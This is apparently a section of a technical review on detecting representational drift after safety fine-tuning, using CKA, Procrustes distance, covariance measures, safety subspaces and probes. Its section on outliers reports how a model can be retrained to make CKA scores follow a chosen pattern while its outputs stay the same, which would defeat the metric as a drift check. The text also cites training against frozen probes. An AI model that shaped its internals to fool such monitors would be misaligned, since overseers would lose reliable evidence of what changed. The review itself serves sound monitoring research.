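Current language models have a few very large coordinates. *LastOPD* (2026) examined five models and found that the largest coordinate was on average 32 to 83 times the size of the median one. Masking depends on how much a coordinate varies across prompts, not on its size alone, because centring removes whatever is constant. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) therefore ranks coordinates by their variance and drops the top five before computing CKA, while *LastOPD* repeats its calculation without the largest 1% of coordinates.

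Deleting coordinates is an easy check, but the cutoff is arbitrary, and the deleted coordinates may themselves have drifted. Reporting the score with and without them avoids having to choose. The coordinates should be selected using the reference model and dropped from both models, as in *How Perturbations Propagate*, which selects them using the unperturbed activations.

### Outliers and deliberate manipulation

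CKA can also fall sharply when hardly anything has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens if two sets of activations are identical except that one point moves further and further away. For a single point $x_i$, their result amounts to

$$\text{CKA} \to \frac{1}{n-1} \cdot \frac{\|x_i\|^2}{\text{average } \|x\|^2} \cdot \sqrt{D}$$

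where $D$ is the effective number of directions that the activations use. With 10,000 prompts, a point of average length and $D = 100$, CKA tends to 0.001, although 9,999 prompts have not moved at all. The distant point's entry in the tuned model's table dwarfs all the others, and the reference model's table has no matching entry.

Davari and colleagues confirmed this on an image classifier, using its activations for 10,000 training pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. They could lower CKA by moving one picture's activation a very large distance, or by moving a whole class a much shorter one. They moved the class in a direction that kept the classes separable, so one linear classifier could still sort both the original and the moved activations with over 90% accuracy when CKA had fallen to almost 0. These results show that a low CKA is not definitive evidence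 that the relations among inputs have fundamentally changed, although *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* treats it as such.

CKA is also sensitive to milder outliers. In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) moved 2% of the points in random directions in two datasets, one synthetic and the other containing 10,000 activations from a vision transformer. As they increased the distance, CKA fell to near zero in both, even though 98% of the points were identical.

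When a drift test gives a low CKA score, it helps to find out which prompts caused it. If the score recovers after removing the few prompts whose representations moved furthest, the drift is limited to those prompts. It may still be important, because an investigator might be looking for something like a sharp change on five questions about animal feelings.

Davari and colleagues also showed that a developer could make CKA scores follow almost any pattern. They retrained the image classifier to preserve its outputs while moving the CKA scores between its layers towards a chosen pattern, such as a grid resembling a Christmas tree or a goblin. Accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points (from 85.9% to 85.5%) when they raised the scores between all layers, and by 0.5 points when they lowered them all. Accuracy on ten classes of small pictures is a narrow test of whether a network's function has stayed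 the same. Davari and colleagues also doubt that such distortions arise in many ordinary applications. But if a developer has trained a model to keep its CKA high, a high CKA is no longer independent evidence that little has changed.

### Too few prompts

The earlier advice to use more prompts than the vectors have entries rests on a bias in CKA. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for its size. For two unrelated sets of random vectors with $d$ entries each, it simplifies to

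$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{d}{d + n + 1}$$

With 300 prompts and 2,048 entries per vector, CKA is about 0.87 for unrelated data. The bias comes from the diagonals of the two tables, which hold each prompt's dot product with itself. These diagonal values are positive in every model, so they raise the score even when the models' representations are unrelated. When there are few prompts and many vector entries, the diagonals make up most of the total.

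Murphy and colleagues compared image classifiers with brain scans of people looking at 720 pictures. When they shuffled the scans across pictures, ordinary CKA barely fell. A debiased version dropped to about zero, as it should. It sets the diagonals to zero and replaces ordinary centring with

$$\tilde{K}_{ij} = K_{ij} - \frac{\sum_l K_{il}}{n-2} - \frac{\sum_k K_{kj}}{n-2} + \frac{\sum_{k,l} K_{kl}}{(n-1)(n-2)} \quad (i \neq j)$$

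The score is then the cosine similarity between $\tilde{K}$ and the corresponding $\tilde{L}$, and it can range from −1 to 1.

A drift test should use the debiased version, because comparing against control runs on the same prompts does not fully remove the bias. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) points out that debiasing corrects for having too few inputs but not for having too few recorded neurons. This is a serious problem for brain scans, but it matters in language models only if someone records a subset of the coordinates to save memory. Debiasing also does not reduce the influence of outliers or dominant coordinates.

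Even without bias, scores vary with the choice of inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between vision models was stable with 10,000 images, but a variant that gives more weight to nearby points still varied slightly more with 30,000.

Computing CKA on small batches and averaging the scores avoids holding a large prompt set in memory, but the result can be inaccurate. When Soares and colleagues tried this with batches of 100, the standard batched scores they tested were off by 0.01 to 0.1, which could easily exceed the drift itself. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) proposes a better method, which averages the parts of the formula across batches and divides only at the end. For linear CKA, one can also sum the three $d \times d$ matrices in the formula batch by batch, provided the centring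 uses the averages over all prompts. The size of these matrices does not depend on the number of prompts.

### Procrustes distance and neighbour-based scores

The orthogonal Procrustes distance is the most useful companion to CKA. It rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over:

$$d_{\text{Proc}} = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\|Y^\top X\|_*$$

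Here $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches space in each of its main directions. If both matrices are first centred and scaled to size 1, the distance ranges from 0 to 2. In the two-coordinate example it is about 0.02, or 1% of its maximum, compared with 0.01% for CKA, so small coordinates count in proportion to their variance.

In Ding and colleagues' deletion test, the Procrustes distance crossed its threshold after 85% of the components had been deleted, when probe accuracy was 70%. They also ran a test much more like a drift study, using 100 copies of BERT that shared their pretraining and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. The copies did about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy on trick sentences designed to defeat shortcuts ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The researchers measured how far each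 copy's activations on ordinary sentences were from those of the best copy. The rank correlation between this distance and the gap in accuracy on the trick sentences was 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA.

So both measures, computed from activations on ordinary inputs, gave some information about behaviour on unusual ones, which is encouraging. But when the models also differed in their pretraining seeds, no measure reached a correlation of 0.25 on either of two other stress tests.

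Like CKA, Procrustes ignores rotation. One extreme point can dominate the total size and distort the distance, and with few prompts and many coordinates, a rotation can make even unrelated points fit well. Procrustes also does not do best on every benchmark. *ReSi* (2024), which tested similarity measures on graph, language and vision models, found that linear CKA did best for language, while Procrustes was consistently in the top half. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that no measure consistently does best across tests. CKA and Procrustes are both quick to compute, and a disagreement between them suggests that the change is in the smaller components.

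Neighbour-based scores measure local structure instead. The simplest, mutual nearest neighbours, finds the $k$ prompts closest to each prompt in each model and counts how many the two models have in common. CKNNA applies the CKA formula only to pairs of prompts that are among each other's $k$ nearest neighbours in both models. *RL's Razor* (2025), a study of why some kinds of fine-tuning cause less forgetting, defines both CKNNA and ordinary CKA. Neighbour-based scores could show that a model has begun to group cheetahs with cars while the broad arrangement of topics stays the same.

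Both nearest-neighbour scores can miss large movements. Soares and colleagues describe three tight clusters, the third of which moves as a block from beside the first to beside the second. Every point keeps its nearest neighbours, so with a suitable $k$ both scores stay at 1. Both scores also fell to near zero in the test with 2% outliers, because the test used dot products to find neighbours, which lets one very long vector become a neighbour of almost everything.

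Soares and colleagues propose a score based on order, the Triplet Similarity Index (TSI). It is the share of triplets for which the two models agree on whether A is closer to B than to C. Unrelated activations score about 0.5 regardless of the number of prompts or coordinates, and a score of 0.8 means that 80% of the comparisons agree. CKA values have no such direct interpretation. *The System Prompt Illusion* counts a layer as affected if its CKA is below 0.95, but that threshold does not follow from the formula. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) also criticizes CKA values as having no intuitive meaning.

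Estimating TSI takes little compute. By their error bound, about 18,500 random triplets put the estimate within 0.01 of the exact value for a given set of prompts, with 95% confidence. If 20 of 1,000 points move, TSI cannot fall below about 0.94, however far they move. So if safety training completely rearranges how a model represents 20 prompts about animals out of 1,000, TSI will barely change. An investigator who suspects drift on a particular topic should test that topic with its own prompt set.

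### Comparing harmful with harmless prompts

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compute CKA for every layer and also look for layers in which the representations of harmful prompts changed more than those of harmless ones. They study the reverse case, in which training on reasoning weakens existing safety. After they fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 chat models on 10,000 worked solutions in maths, code and other subjects, the share of harmful requests fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the 7B model.

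For each layer, they divided the CKA distance on 300 harmful prompts by the distance on 300 harmless ones:

$$r_{\text{CKA}} = \frac{1 - \text{CKA}_{\text{harmful}}}{1 - \text{CKA}_{\text{harmless}}}$$

They interpret a ratio above 1 as change specific to safety and a ratio below 1 as general adaptation to the new training. The table lists the main groups of layers, numbered from 0.

| Model | Layers | Ratio | CKA distance, harmful prompts |
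|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 2–11 | 1.20–2.21 | 0.011–0.034 |
| 3B | 12–16 | 0.85–0.95 | 0.049–0.071 |
| 3B | 20–26 | 1.45–2.27 | 0.080–0.225 |
| 3B | 33–35 | 1.02–1.05 | 0.482–0.541 |
| 7B | 5–11 | 1.13–1.33 | 0.038–0.094 |
| 7B | 15–19 | 1.25–1.50 | 0.154–0.237 |
| 7B | 21–27 | 0.70–0.91 | 0.244–0.326 |

The highest ratio, 2.27, is at layer 23 of the 3B model, where the distances were 0.181 and 0.080. Layer 6 has a ratio of 2.21, from distances of only 0.024 and 0.011, but Zhu and colleagues dismiss the early layers as noise because almost nothing changed there. If the second distance at layer 6 had been 0.016, the ratio would have dropped to 1.5.

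They are right to distrust a ratio of two tiny numbers, but they did not measure the noise. The profile comes from one training run per model and has no error bars. Their cutoff also looks less natural in the 7B model. Layer 9 of that model has a ratio of 1.32 and a distance of 0.079, almost exactly the distance at layer 20 of the 3B model, where the peak they accept begins. Repeated runs or a bootstrap over prompts would show whether the early ratios are stable.

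There is some evidence that the ratio is a rough guide to which layers to intervene on. Zhu and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on movement along a direction that separates refusing from complying. In the 7B model, penalising layers 15–19 reduced the rate of fulfilled harmful requests to 11.3%, but extending the penalty to layer 23, which brought in layers with ratios below 1, raised it to 19.3%. In the 3B model, penalising the peak layers reduced the rate only to 18.7%, and they had to include layers 19–32 to bring it back down to 10.0%.

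A ratio above 1 does not prove that harmful prompts moved further. *The System Prompt Illusion* gives a bound under which the same amount of movement can produce a larger CKA distance when the prompts start closer together. If the harmful requests resemble one another more than the harmless ones do, the ratio could exceed 1 even if fine-tuning moved both sets by the same amount. A control run on the same two sets would show whether this is happening.

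Zhu and colleagues also used the ordinary CKA formula on sets of only 300 prompts, although each activation vector had 2,048 or 3,584 entries. For the 3B model, the random-data approximation gives a bias of 0.87. The actual bias is probably smaller, because CKA in that model's last layer was as low as 0.46. The model's activations must vary mainly along far fewer than 2,048 directions. But the bias could still differ between harmful and harmless prompts, and the debiased formula would be an easy fix.

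In a study of safety fine-tuning, the harmful prompts would be target inputs and the harmless ones off-target. A high ratio would show where the intended change is concentrated, while unintended drift would appear in the denominator. The ratio alone can't show how large that drift is. At layer 35 of the 3B model, the CKA distance was above 0.5 on both sets, but the ratio was only 1.02.

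## Comparing means, covariances and subspaces

Comparing the means and covariances of the two models' activations can reveal constant shifts and rotations that CKA does not detect. Some of these comparisons also return a direction in activation space that an investigator can examine next.

### The centre and shape of a cloud

The activations for $n$ prompts at one layer form a cloud of points $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Its mean and covariance matrix are

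$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top$$

The mean is the centre of the cloud, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes its size and shape. Each diagonal entry of $\Sigma$ is the variance of one coordinate, and each off-diagonal entry measures how strongly two coordinates vary together. The variance along a unit vector $v$ is $v^\top \Sigma v$. Below, the subscripts $R$ and $T$ mark the reference and tuned models.

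The simplest comparison is the mean shift, $\|\mu_T - \mu_R\|$. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses it to compare several ways of fine-tuning the same model and reports it separately for each benchmark's prompts. Pooling the prompts could hide a change, because shifts in opposite directions cancel in the mean.

A related measure compares the distance between the mean representations of two groups of prompts before and after fine-tuning. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* divides the distance after by the distance before, so a ratio below 1 means that the means are closer together in the tuned model. The paper studies the reverse case, the effect of task fine-tuning on alignment. In its experiments, SFT reduced the distance for some concepts and left it fairly stable for others, such as stereotypes, while reinforcement learning on checkable answers preserved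 it. The same ratio would work for an off-target pair such as animals and objects, but it would miss a change in the direction between the means if the distance stayed the same.

### Measuring a change of shape

The Frobenius distance between two covariance matrices, $\|\Sigma_T - \Sigma_R\|_F$, is the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. The Bures–Wasserstein distance is

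$$d_{BW}^2 = \text{tr}\,\Sigma_R + \text{tr}\,\Sigma_T - 2\,\text{tr}\left(\Sigma_R^{1/2}\,\Sigma_T\,\Sigma_R^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}$$

where $\text{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. If both matrices are diagonal, this is just the sum of the squared differences between the coordinates' standard deviations.

Suppose one coordinate's standard deviation grows from 10 to 11 and another's from 1 to 2. Each change adds 1 to the squared Bures–Wasserstein distance. But the variances grow by 21 and 3, so the first change adds 49 times as much as the second to the squared Frobenius distance. Bures–Wasserstein is usually the better choice for measuring drift because a few large coordinates dominate it less.

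It also combines neatly with the mean shift:

$$W^2 = \|\mu_T - \mu_R\|^2 + d_{BW}^2$$

This is the squared Wasserstein distance between two Gaussian distributions with these means and covariances. It equals the smallest average squared distance that points must move to turn one distribution into the other.

In the earlier four-point example, the reference model placed prompts at (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), and fine-tuning stretched the second coordinate by 3. The covariances are $\text{diag}(0.5, 0.5)$ before and $\text{diag}(0.5, 4.5)$ after. The Frobenius distance is 4, and

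$$d_{BW}^2 = \left(\sqrt{0.5}-\sqrt{0.5}\right)^2 + \left(\sqrt{4.5}-\sqrt{0.5}\right)^2 = 2$$

If fine-tuning also moved every point by (3,0), $W^2$ would rise to $9 + 2 = 11$. CKA would stay at 0.78.

### Finding the most stretched directions

A distance gives no hint of where the change is. For that, one can look for the direction along which the variance has grown by the largest factor:

$$\lambda = \frac{v^\top \Sigma_T\, v}{v^\top \Sigma_R\, v}$$

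The directions that make this ratio largest, smallest or otherwise stationary solve $\Sigma_T v = \lambda \Sigma_R v$, where the values $\lambda$ are the generalized eigenvalues. In the example, they are 1 for the first coordinate and 9 for the second. A value below 1 means that fine-tuning reduced the variance along that direction. Where the variance increased, reading the prompts with the highest and lowest projections onto the direction may suggest what it encodes.

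The ratio doesn't depend on how much of the total variance a direction carries. If a direction with 1% of the variance and a dominant one are stretched equally, they get the same $\lambda$, even though the first would barely affect CKA. This makes generalized eigenvalues sensitive to small changes, but also to noise in directions that hardly vary.

### Leading subspaces and effective rank

Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks the independent directions of a cloud by variance. To compare the $k$ leading directions of two models, put them in the columns of matrices $Q_R$ and $Q_T$ and take the singular values $\sigma_i$ of their product:

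$$\cos\theta_i = \sigma_i\left(Q_R^\top Q_T\right)$$

The $\theta_i$ are the principal angles. An angle of 0° means that both subspaces contain the direction, and an angle of 90° means that the direction has no counterpart in the other model's subspace.

Large angles between subspaces are normal in high dimensions, so they need a baseline. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) trained Gemma 2 9B on ordinary instructions with LoRA, which learns a small add-on to frozen weights. Prasanth K then compared SAE features for the add-on's effect with features for the original model, using the 256 leading directions of each set. The angles averaged 73.7° and none was below 20°, which Prasanth K takes as confirmation that the subspaces are substantially separate. But two random 256-dimensional subspaces of the model's 3,584-dimensional space would average about 77° and would almost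 never have an angle below 50°. The two sets are therefore nearly unrelated, but there is no sign that training avoided the original features.

Effective rank measures how many directions a cloud uses. If $p_i$ is the share of total variance along principal direction $i$, a common definition is

$$\text{erank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

In the four-point example, the effective rank falls from 2 to about 1.38 because the second coordinate now holds 90% of the variance. A sharp fall on off-target prompts would suggest that the tuned model no longer represents some distinctions that the reference model did. An unchanged value is weaker evidence that the representations stayed the same, since a model can use the same number of directions to represent different things.

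### PCA shift

PCA shift measures only the part of the mean shift that lies along the reference model's two leading directions, $c_1$ and $c_2$. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, average its length over all $L$ layers to get the mean PCA distance:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sqrt{\left(c_1^{(l)}\cdot\Delta\mu^{(l)}\right)^2+\left(c_2^{(l)}\cdot\Delta\mu^{(l)}\right)^2}, \qquad \Delta\mu = \mu_T-\mu_R$$

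They used it to study the unlearning of harmless material, namely computer code and abstracts of scientific papers. They processed 100 unlearning requests in a row on Yi-6B, an open language model, using a method that raises the model's error on the material to be forgotten. At a low learning rate, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 9.1% on that material and from 65.5% to 6.2% on the material to be kept. The mean PCA distances were 11.5 and 8.8. Brief retraining on the forgotten material restored accuracy on both sets.

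At a learning rate six times as high, accuracy fell to roughly zero on both sets, but the distances exceeded 120 and the same retraining recovered only about 2% accuracy. The distance therefore distinguished recoverable from lasting damage when accuracy before retraining did not. At both learning rates, the off-target activations moved nearly as far as the target ones. Without a control fine-tune, one cannot tell how much of that movement came from unlearning this particular material.

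A two-direction summary can also fail to track harm. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B on maths and measured a version of PCA shift on unrelated tasks, such as conversation and following instructions.

| Training | PCA shift on non-reasoning tasks | Average score (45.7 before training) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers without extended thinking | 113.7 | 29.0 |
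| SFT, answers with extended thinking | 38.2 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 36.9 | 53.2 |

Huan and colleagues stress that reinforcement learning caused the smallest shift on every kind of input. On these tasks, though, the model with the worst score shifted almost as little, and the model that shifted three times as far scored better. Their version of the measure also averages positions over layers before computing the distance, so opposite shifts in different layers cancel out.

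Xu and colleagues also report the cosine similarity between the two models' first principal directions, and interpret −1 as a flip. The sign of a principal direction is arbitrary, so −1 means the direction has not changed. If the two largest variances are nearly equal, a tiny change can also swap the first two principal directions and reduce the similarity from 1 to 0. Principal angles between the two-dimensional subspaces that these directions span in each model avoid both problems.

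### When the comparison misleads

**Fewer prompts than coordinates.** A covariance matrix estimated from $n$ prompts has nonzero variance in at most $n-1$ independent directions. With 300 prompts and the 1,152 coordinates of Gemma 3 1B, the estimated variance is zero in at least 853 directions, and computing the generalized eigenvalues involves dividing by zero. Adding prompts improves the estimate slowly. If the true variance is 1 in every direction and there are four times as many prompts as coordinates, the estimated variances still range from about 0.25 to 2.25.

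Running the same prompts through both models cancels some of this error, but the largest of 1,152 ratios will still tend to be noisy. It is safer to keep only the reference model's leading 50 or so directions, find the most stretched direction using half the prompts, and measure its variance ratio on the other half. However, this method misses changes in the discarded directions.

**Shrinkage.** Another remedy mixes each estimated covariance with a round cloud of the same average variance,

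$$\hat\Sigma = (1-\alpha)\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\text{tr}\,\Sigma}{d}\,I$$

which makes the matrix invertible. But with $\alpha = 0.1$, the generalized eigenvalues in the four-point example change from 1 and 9 to 1.4 and 8.6. Shrinkage has created a stretch in a coordinate that never changed, because the tuned model's average variance is larger. Shrinking both matrices towards the reference model's average gives 1 and 8.2, which understates the real change but adds no false one.

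**A few very large coordinates** can dominate the mean shift, both covariance distances and the effective rank. A coordinate that is nearly constant across prompts has little effect on the covariance, but if its value is 1,000 and fine-tuning changes it by 2%, the mean moves by 20 in that coordinate. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation in the reference model reduces the problem for variable coordinates but worsens it for nearly constant ones, so it helps to report results with and without the largest coordinates, as with CKA.

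**Inputs that swap places.** If fine-tuning exchanges the prompts at (1,0) and (0,1) in the four-point example, the set of points stays the same. The mean shift and covariance distances are therefore zero, and both generalized eigenvalues are 1. CKA, which tracks individual prompts, falls to 0.5. Rotating the cloud by 45° also leaves its covariance unchanged, because the cloud is equally wide in both directions. Covariance measures therefore complement CKA and Procrustes distance but cannot replace them.

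All of these comparisons except effective rank and the ratio of gaps between prompt groups also need a shared basis, meaning that coordinate 7 must play the same role in both models. Without one, covariances can differ greatly even if the two models represent everything identically. A tuned model normally keeps the reference model's basis, and Altaf's weight-similarity check can confirm that the two are related. Rotating one model's representations to fit the other's gives unrelated models a common basis, but doing this to a reference model and its tuned version would erase any rotation that the training caused.

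No published study seems to test covariance distances or generalized eigenvalues on a safety-tuned model and a matched control. *AEGIS* (2026) comes closest to using them on a fine-tuned model. It adds the squared Wasserstein distance to the training objective to stop an image-and-language model from forgetting while it learns to control a robot. To reduce computation, it uses only the diagonal of each covariance matrix, so it would not detect two coordinates becoming correlated if their variances stayed the same. For safety training, nobody has yet established how large a covariance change must be before behaviour changes, or how often these measures raise false alarms.

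### Splitting drift into a safety subspace and the rest

If a model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests along only a few directions, an investigator could separate the drift along those directions from the drift elsewhere. Let the $k$ columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors spanning this safety subspace, and let $\delta = h_T - h_R$ be the change in one prompt's activation $h$. Then

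$$\|\delta\|^2 = \|U^\top\delta\|^2 + \|\delta - UU^\top\delta\|^2$$

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, apply this idea to guard models, which screen prompts for other AI systems. They study the reverse case, in which harmless fine-tuning damages safety. To find the subspace, they centred the activations of 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts separately, added 32 enlarged copies of the difference between the two means, and took the 32 leading directions of the result. Their drift ratio compares the average movement within the subspace with the average total movement, and their Fisher score measures how well the two classes are separated:

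$$\rho = \frac{\text{average } \|U^\top\delta\|}{\text{average } \|\delta\|}, \qquad FS = \frac{\|\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}\|}{\sigma_{\text{harmful}}+\sigma_{\text{harmless}}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the average spread within a class. They then trained three guard models on 2,000 ordinary instructions. The table gives results for the last layer, with refusals measured on 20 harmful prompts.

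| Guard model | Refusals | Drift ratio | Fisher score | Distance between class means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% → 0% | 0.77 | 0.68 → 0.00 | 12.19 → 0.00 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 5% → 15% | 0.51 | 0.62 → 0.47 | 12.34 → 9.97 |
| WildGuard | 35% → 5% | 0.65 | 0.97 → 1.01 | 11.03 → 7.94 |

Hossain and colleagues take Granite Guardian's ratio to mean that 77% of all activation change was in the safety subspace. Because the ratio compares lengths, the share of squared change is closer to 59%. That is still far more than a random subspace would contain. For the two larger models, which have 4,096 coordinates, a random subspace would give a ratio of about 0.09.

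But the subspace is not specific to safety. Only 58 of the 80 prompts were distinct, so the matrix behind the subspace spans at most 57 directions. The leading 32 must capture most of the variation among these prompts, including differences in topic and wording. Fine-tuning of any kind might move activations mainly along such directions. A subspace of the same size built from two harmless topics, such as cooking and history, would be a fairer baseline than a random one.

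The Granite Guardian result may be due to a numerical fault. The Fisher score, CKA and the cosine similarity between old and new activations all fell to 0.00, which would also happen if every activation had become zero. For all 20 prompts, the tuned model neither refused nor complied, which suggests general damage more than a specific loss of safety.

The paper concludes that CKA and the Fisher score predict safety better than the size of the drift does. Granite Guardian's results give this some support. When the team added a penalty on movement within the subspace, the model's refusals recovered to 75% and its CKA to 0.98, while movement in the subspace fell only from 48.6 to 30.4. WildGuard is a counterexample because its Fisher score rose slightly even though its refusals fell from seven prompts to one. The share of successful attacks on WildGuard also rose from 9.2% to 17.1% on four larger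 sets of harmful prompts, so the loss of safety was real. CKA was 0.83 for both WildGuard and LlamaGuard-3, even though LlamaGuard-3's refusals rose from one prompt to three.

### The dispute over safety subspaces

The drift ratio assumes that some directions are specific to safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025). They took the difference in weights between each pretrained model and its aligned version, and treated the leading directions of that difference as the candidate safety subspace. They also tried a subspace based on safety-only training. Three of their four experiments examine weights, and the last examines activations.

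1. **Keeping only the candidate directions.** They fine-tuned the aligned models on either maths problems or harmful answers, then kept only the part of each weight update inside the candidate subspace. The subspace held about the same share of both updates as random subspaces did. Yet what it held had more effect on behaviour than a random part of the same size, raising maths scores after maths training and harmfulness after harmful training.
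2. **Removing the candidate directions.** They trained on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers, then deleted the part of the update inside the subspace. Harmfulness and maths scores fell together, so the deletion did not single out the harm.
3. **Comparing updates.** If safety had its own directions, alignment training and harmful training should both change them, in opposite ways. But the overlap between those two updates was never the largest. For the aligned models, the maths and harmful updates overlapped most.
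4. **Comparing activations.** They ran 5,000 prompts from each of three sets, one of maths problems and two of harmful text, through the models. The leading subspaces of all three overlapped more than chance, and the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with maths.

Ponkshe and colleagues' results held when they replaced the safety training with DPO. They conclude that safety is entangled with general learning, and that the candidate directions amplify both helpful and harmful behaviour.

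Their figures for Llama 2 7B fit this less well. When they kept half of the directions, the candidate subspace moved the harmfulness score 52% of the way from the aligned model's to the fully fine-tuned model's, compared with 21% and 25% for two random controls. For maths the figures were 60% and 50%. The activation experiment is also limited, because two sets of activations can spread along the same directions and still have different means. Overlap between leading subspaces is therefore compatible with the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found by subtracting means.

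Several defences against harmful fine-tuning protect safety by constraining a limited set of directions. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) restricts weight updates so that they barely affect activations on harmful prompts. Removing that restriction raised the harmfulness score from 3.6 to 52.0, while task accuracy rose only from 28.0 to 28.6. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) finds that the weight updates for different refusal examples point in much the same few directions. *LSSF* (2026) reports that adding a few safety directions to a model's weights made it safer with little loss of general ability.

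The choice of basis seems to matter too. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, froze the parts of a safety-tuned Llama 2 7B that mattered most for refusals, then trained it on another task. Without freezing, a harmfulness measure averaged over four kinds of attack reached 53.8. Freezing 10% of the original weights reduced it to 34.0, and freezing 50% reduced it to 18.4. When they rewrote the weights in terms of the principal directions of the model's activations on harmful prompts and refusals, freezing 10% reduced it to 14.7. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) also argues that safety directions are easier to separate among SAE features than in raw activations.

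These results can be reconciled if a small set of directions is important for safety but also serves other purposes. Protecting those directions would then preserve refusals without proving that they encode nothing else. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) reports that safety regions identified from different datasets did not converge on the same parameters, which is another reason for caution.

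In a drift test, therefore, an investigator cannot tell whether a change was intended just from whether it lies inside or outside a safety subspace. The investigator can still use this split by rebuilding the subspace from a second set of harmful prompts, computing the drift ratio on off-target inputs, and checking whether the safety run's ratio differs from those of the control runs.

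## Using probes to test what information survives

Geometric measures show how far activations have moved, but not whether the tuned model still distinguishes, say, animals from objects. A probe tests this directly. If it can predict a label for new prompts from their activations, the activations carry information about that label.

### The frozen probe and the fresh probe

A linear probe gives each activation $x$ the score

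$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

and predicts "animal" if the score is positive. Training chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to fit a set of labelled prompts, usually by logistic regression. A simpler method sets $w$ to the difference between the mean activations of the two classes, as Arditi and colleagues did to find the refusal direction. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), a study of moving probes between different models, the simpler probes matched or beat logistic regression.

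Checking a concept for drift takes two tests on the same held-out prompts:

1. Train a probe on the reference model and apply it to the tuned model with nothing changed, including any scaling of the coordinates. This is the frozen probe.
2. Train a new probe on the tuned model, with the same training prompts and settings. This is the fresh probe.

In the invented example below, a probe that predicts whether a text is about an animal has an accuracy of 0.92 on the reference model, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

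| Frozen probe | Fresh probe | Behaviour | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 0.92 | Unchanged | Little has changed |
| 0.61 | 0.91 | Either | The information has moved |
| 0.61 | 0.63 | Either | The information is no longer linearly readable here |
| 0.91 | 0.92 | Changed | The information survives, but the model may use it differently |

A frozen probe alone cannot distinguish moved information from lost information, and a fresh probe alone cannot show whether surviving information has moved.

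With 200 test prompts, a probe accuracy of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.02, so a fall to 0.91 could easily be sampling noise. Interpreting a larger fall requires comparing it with the changes seen in control fine-tunes.

### Moved or lost

If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation, all of a frozen probe's scores shift by the same amount, and the probe may classify everything as an animal even though the two groups are as far apart as before. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a shift of this kind in a model trained against a frozen probe. Refitting only $b$ shows whether a shift caused the failure. The AUC also helps because a uniform shift doesn't change it. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation).

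A change in formatting can also lower a frozen probe's score. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) tested frozen probes on networks with random weights. The probes scored 21–29% on new text with numbered sentences and 11–12% on the same text without the numbers. The networks had not changed, so a careless change of chat template could easily be mistaken for drift.

When the fresh probe succeeds and the frozen one fails, the original signal may have moved, but the result doesn't prove it. After refusal training, for example, a fresh probe for harmfulness might be detecting new activations related to refusing instead. Running the fresh probe on the reference model gives a hint, because if it works there too, it is detecting something both models represent.

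When both probes fail, the information may survive in a nonlinear form, in another layer or at another token. A probe may also score well above chance even when the information has been completely removed. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) examined unlearning in an image classifier with ten classes. A probe recovered the class to be forgotten 98.2% of the time from the original network and 45.1% from a network retrained from scratch, which was the standard for true forgetting. An unlearning method that left the probe at 45% would therefore have done as well as retraining.

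### Controls for probes

Some of a probe's accuracy may come from the probe itself or from the prompts. Training the probe on randomly shuffled labels checks for the first of these. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe identified which of ten emotions a text described 63.6% of the time, but only 10.6% of the time with shuffled labels, which is about the rate of guessing. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) uses a stricter check that assigns each word a random part of speech. A probe that only memorises words would fit these labels as well as the real ones.

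Testing a probe on separate prompts matters most when there are few prompts. Suppose activations vary equally in 100 directions, and someone randomly labels 32 prompts to form two groups of 16. The direction between the group means will still separate those same prompts by about 3.5 standard deviations.

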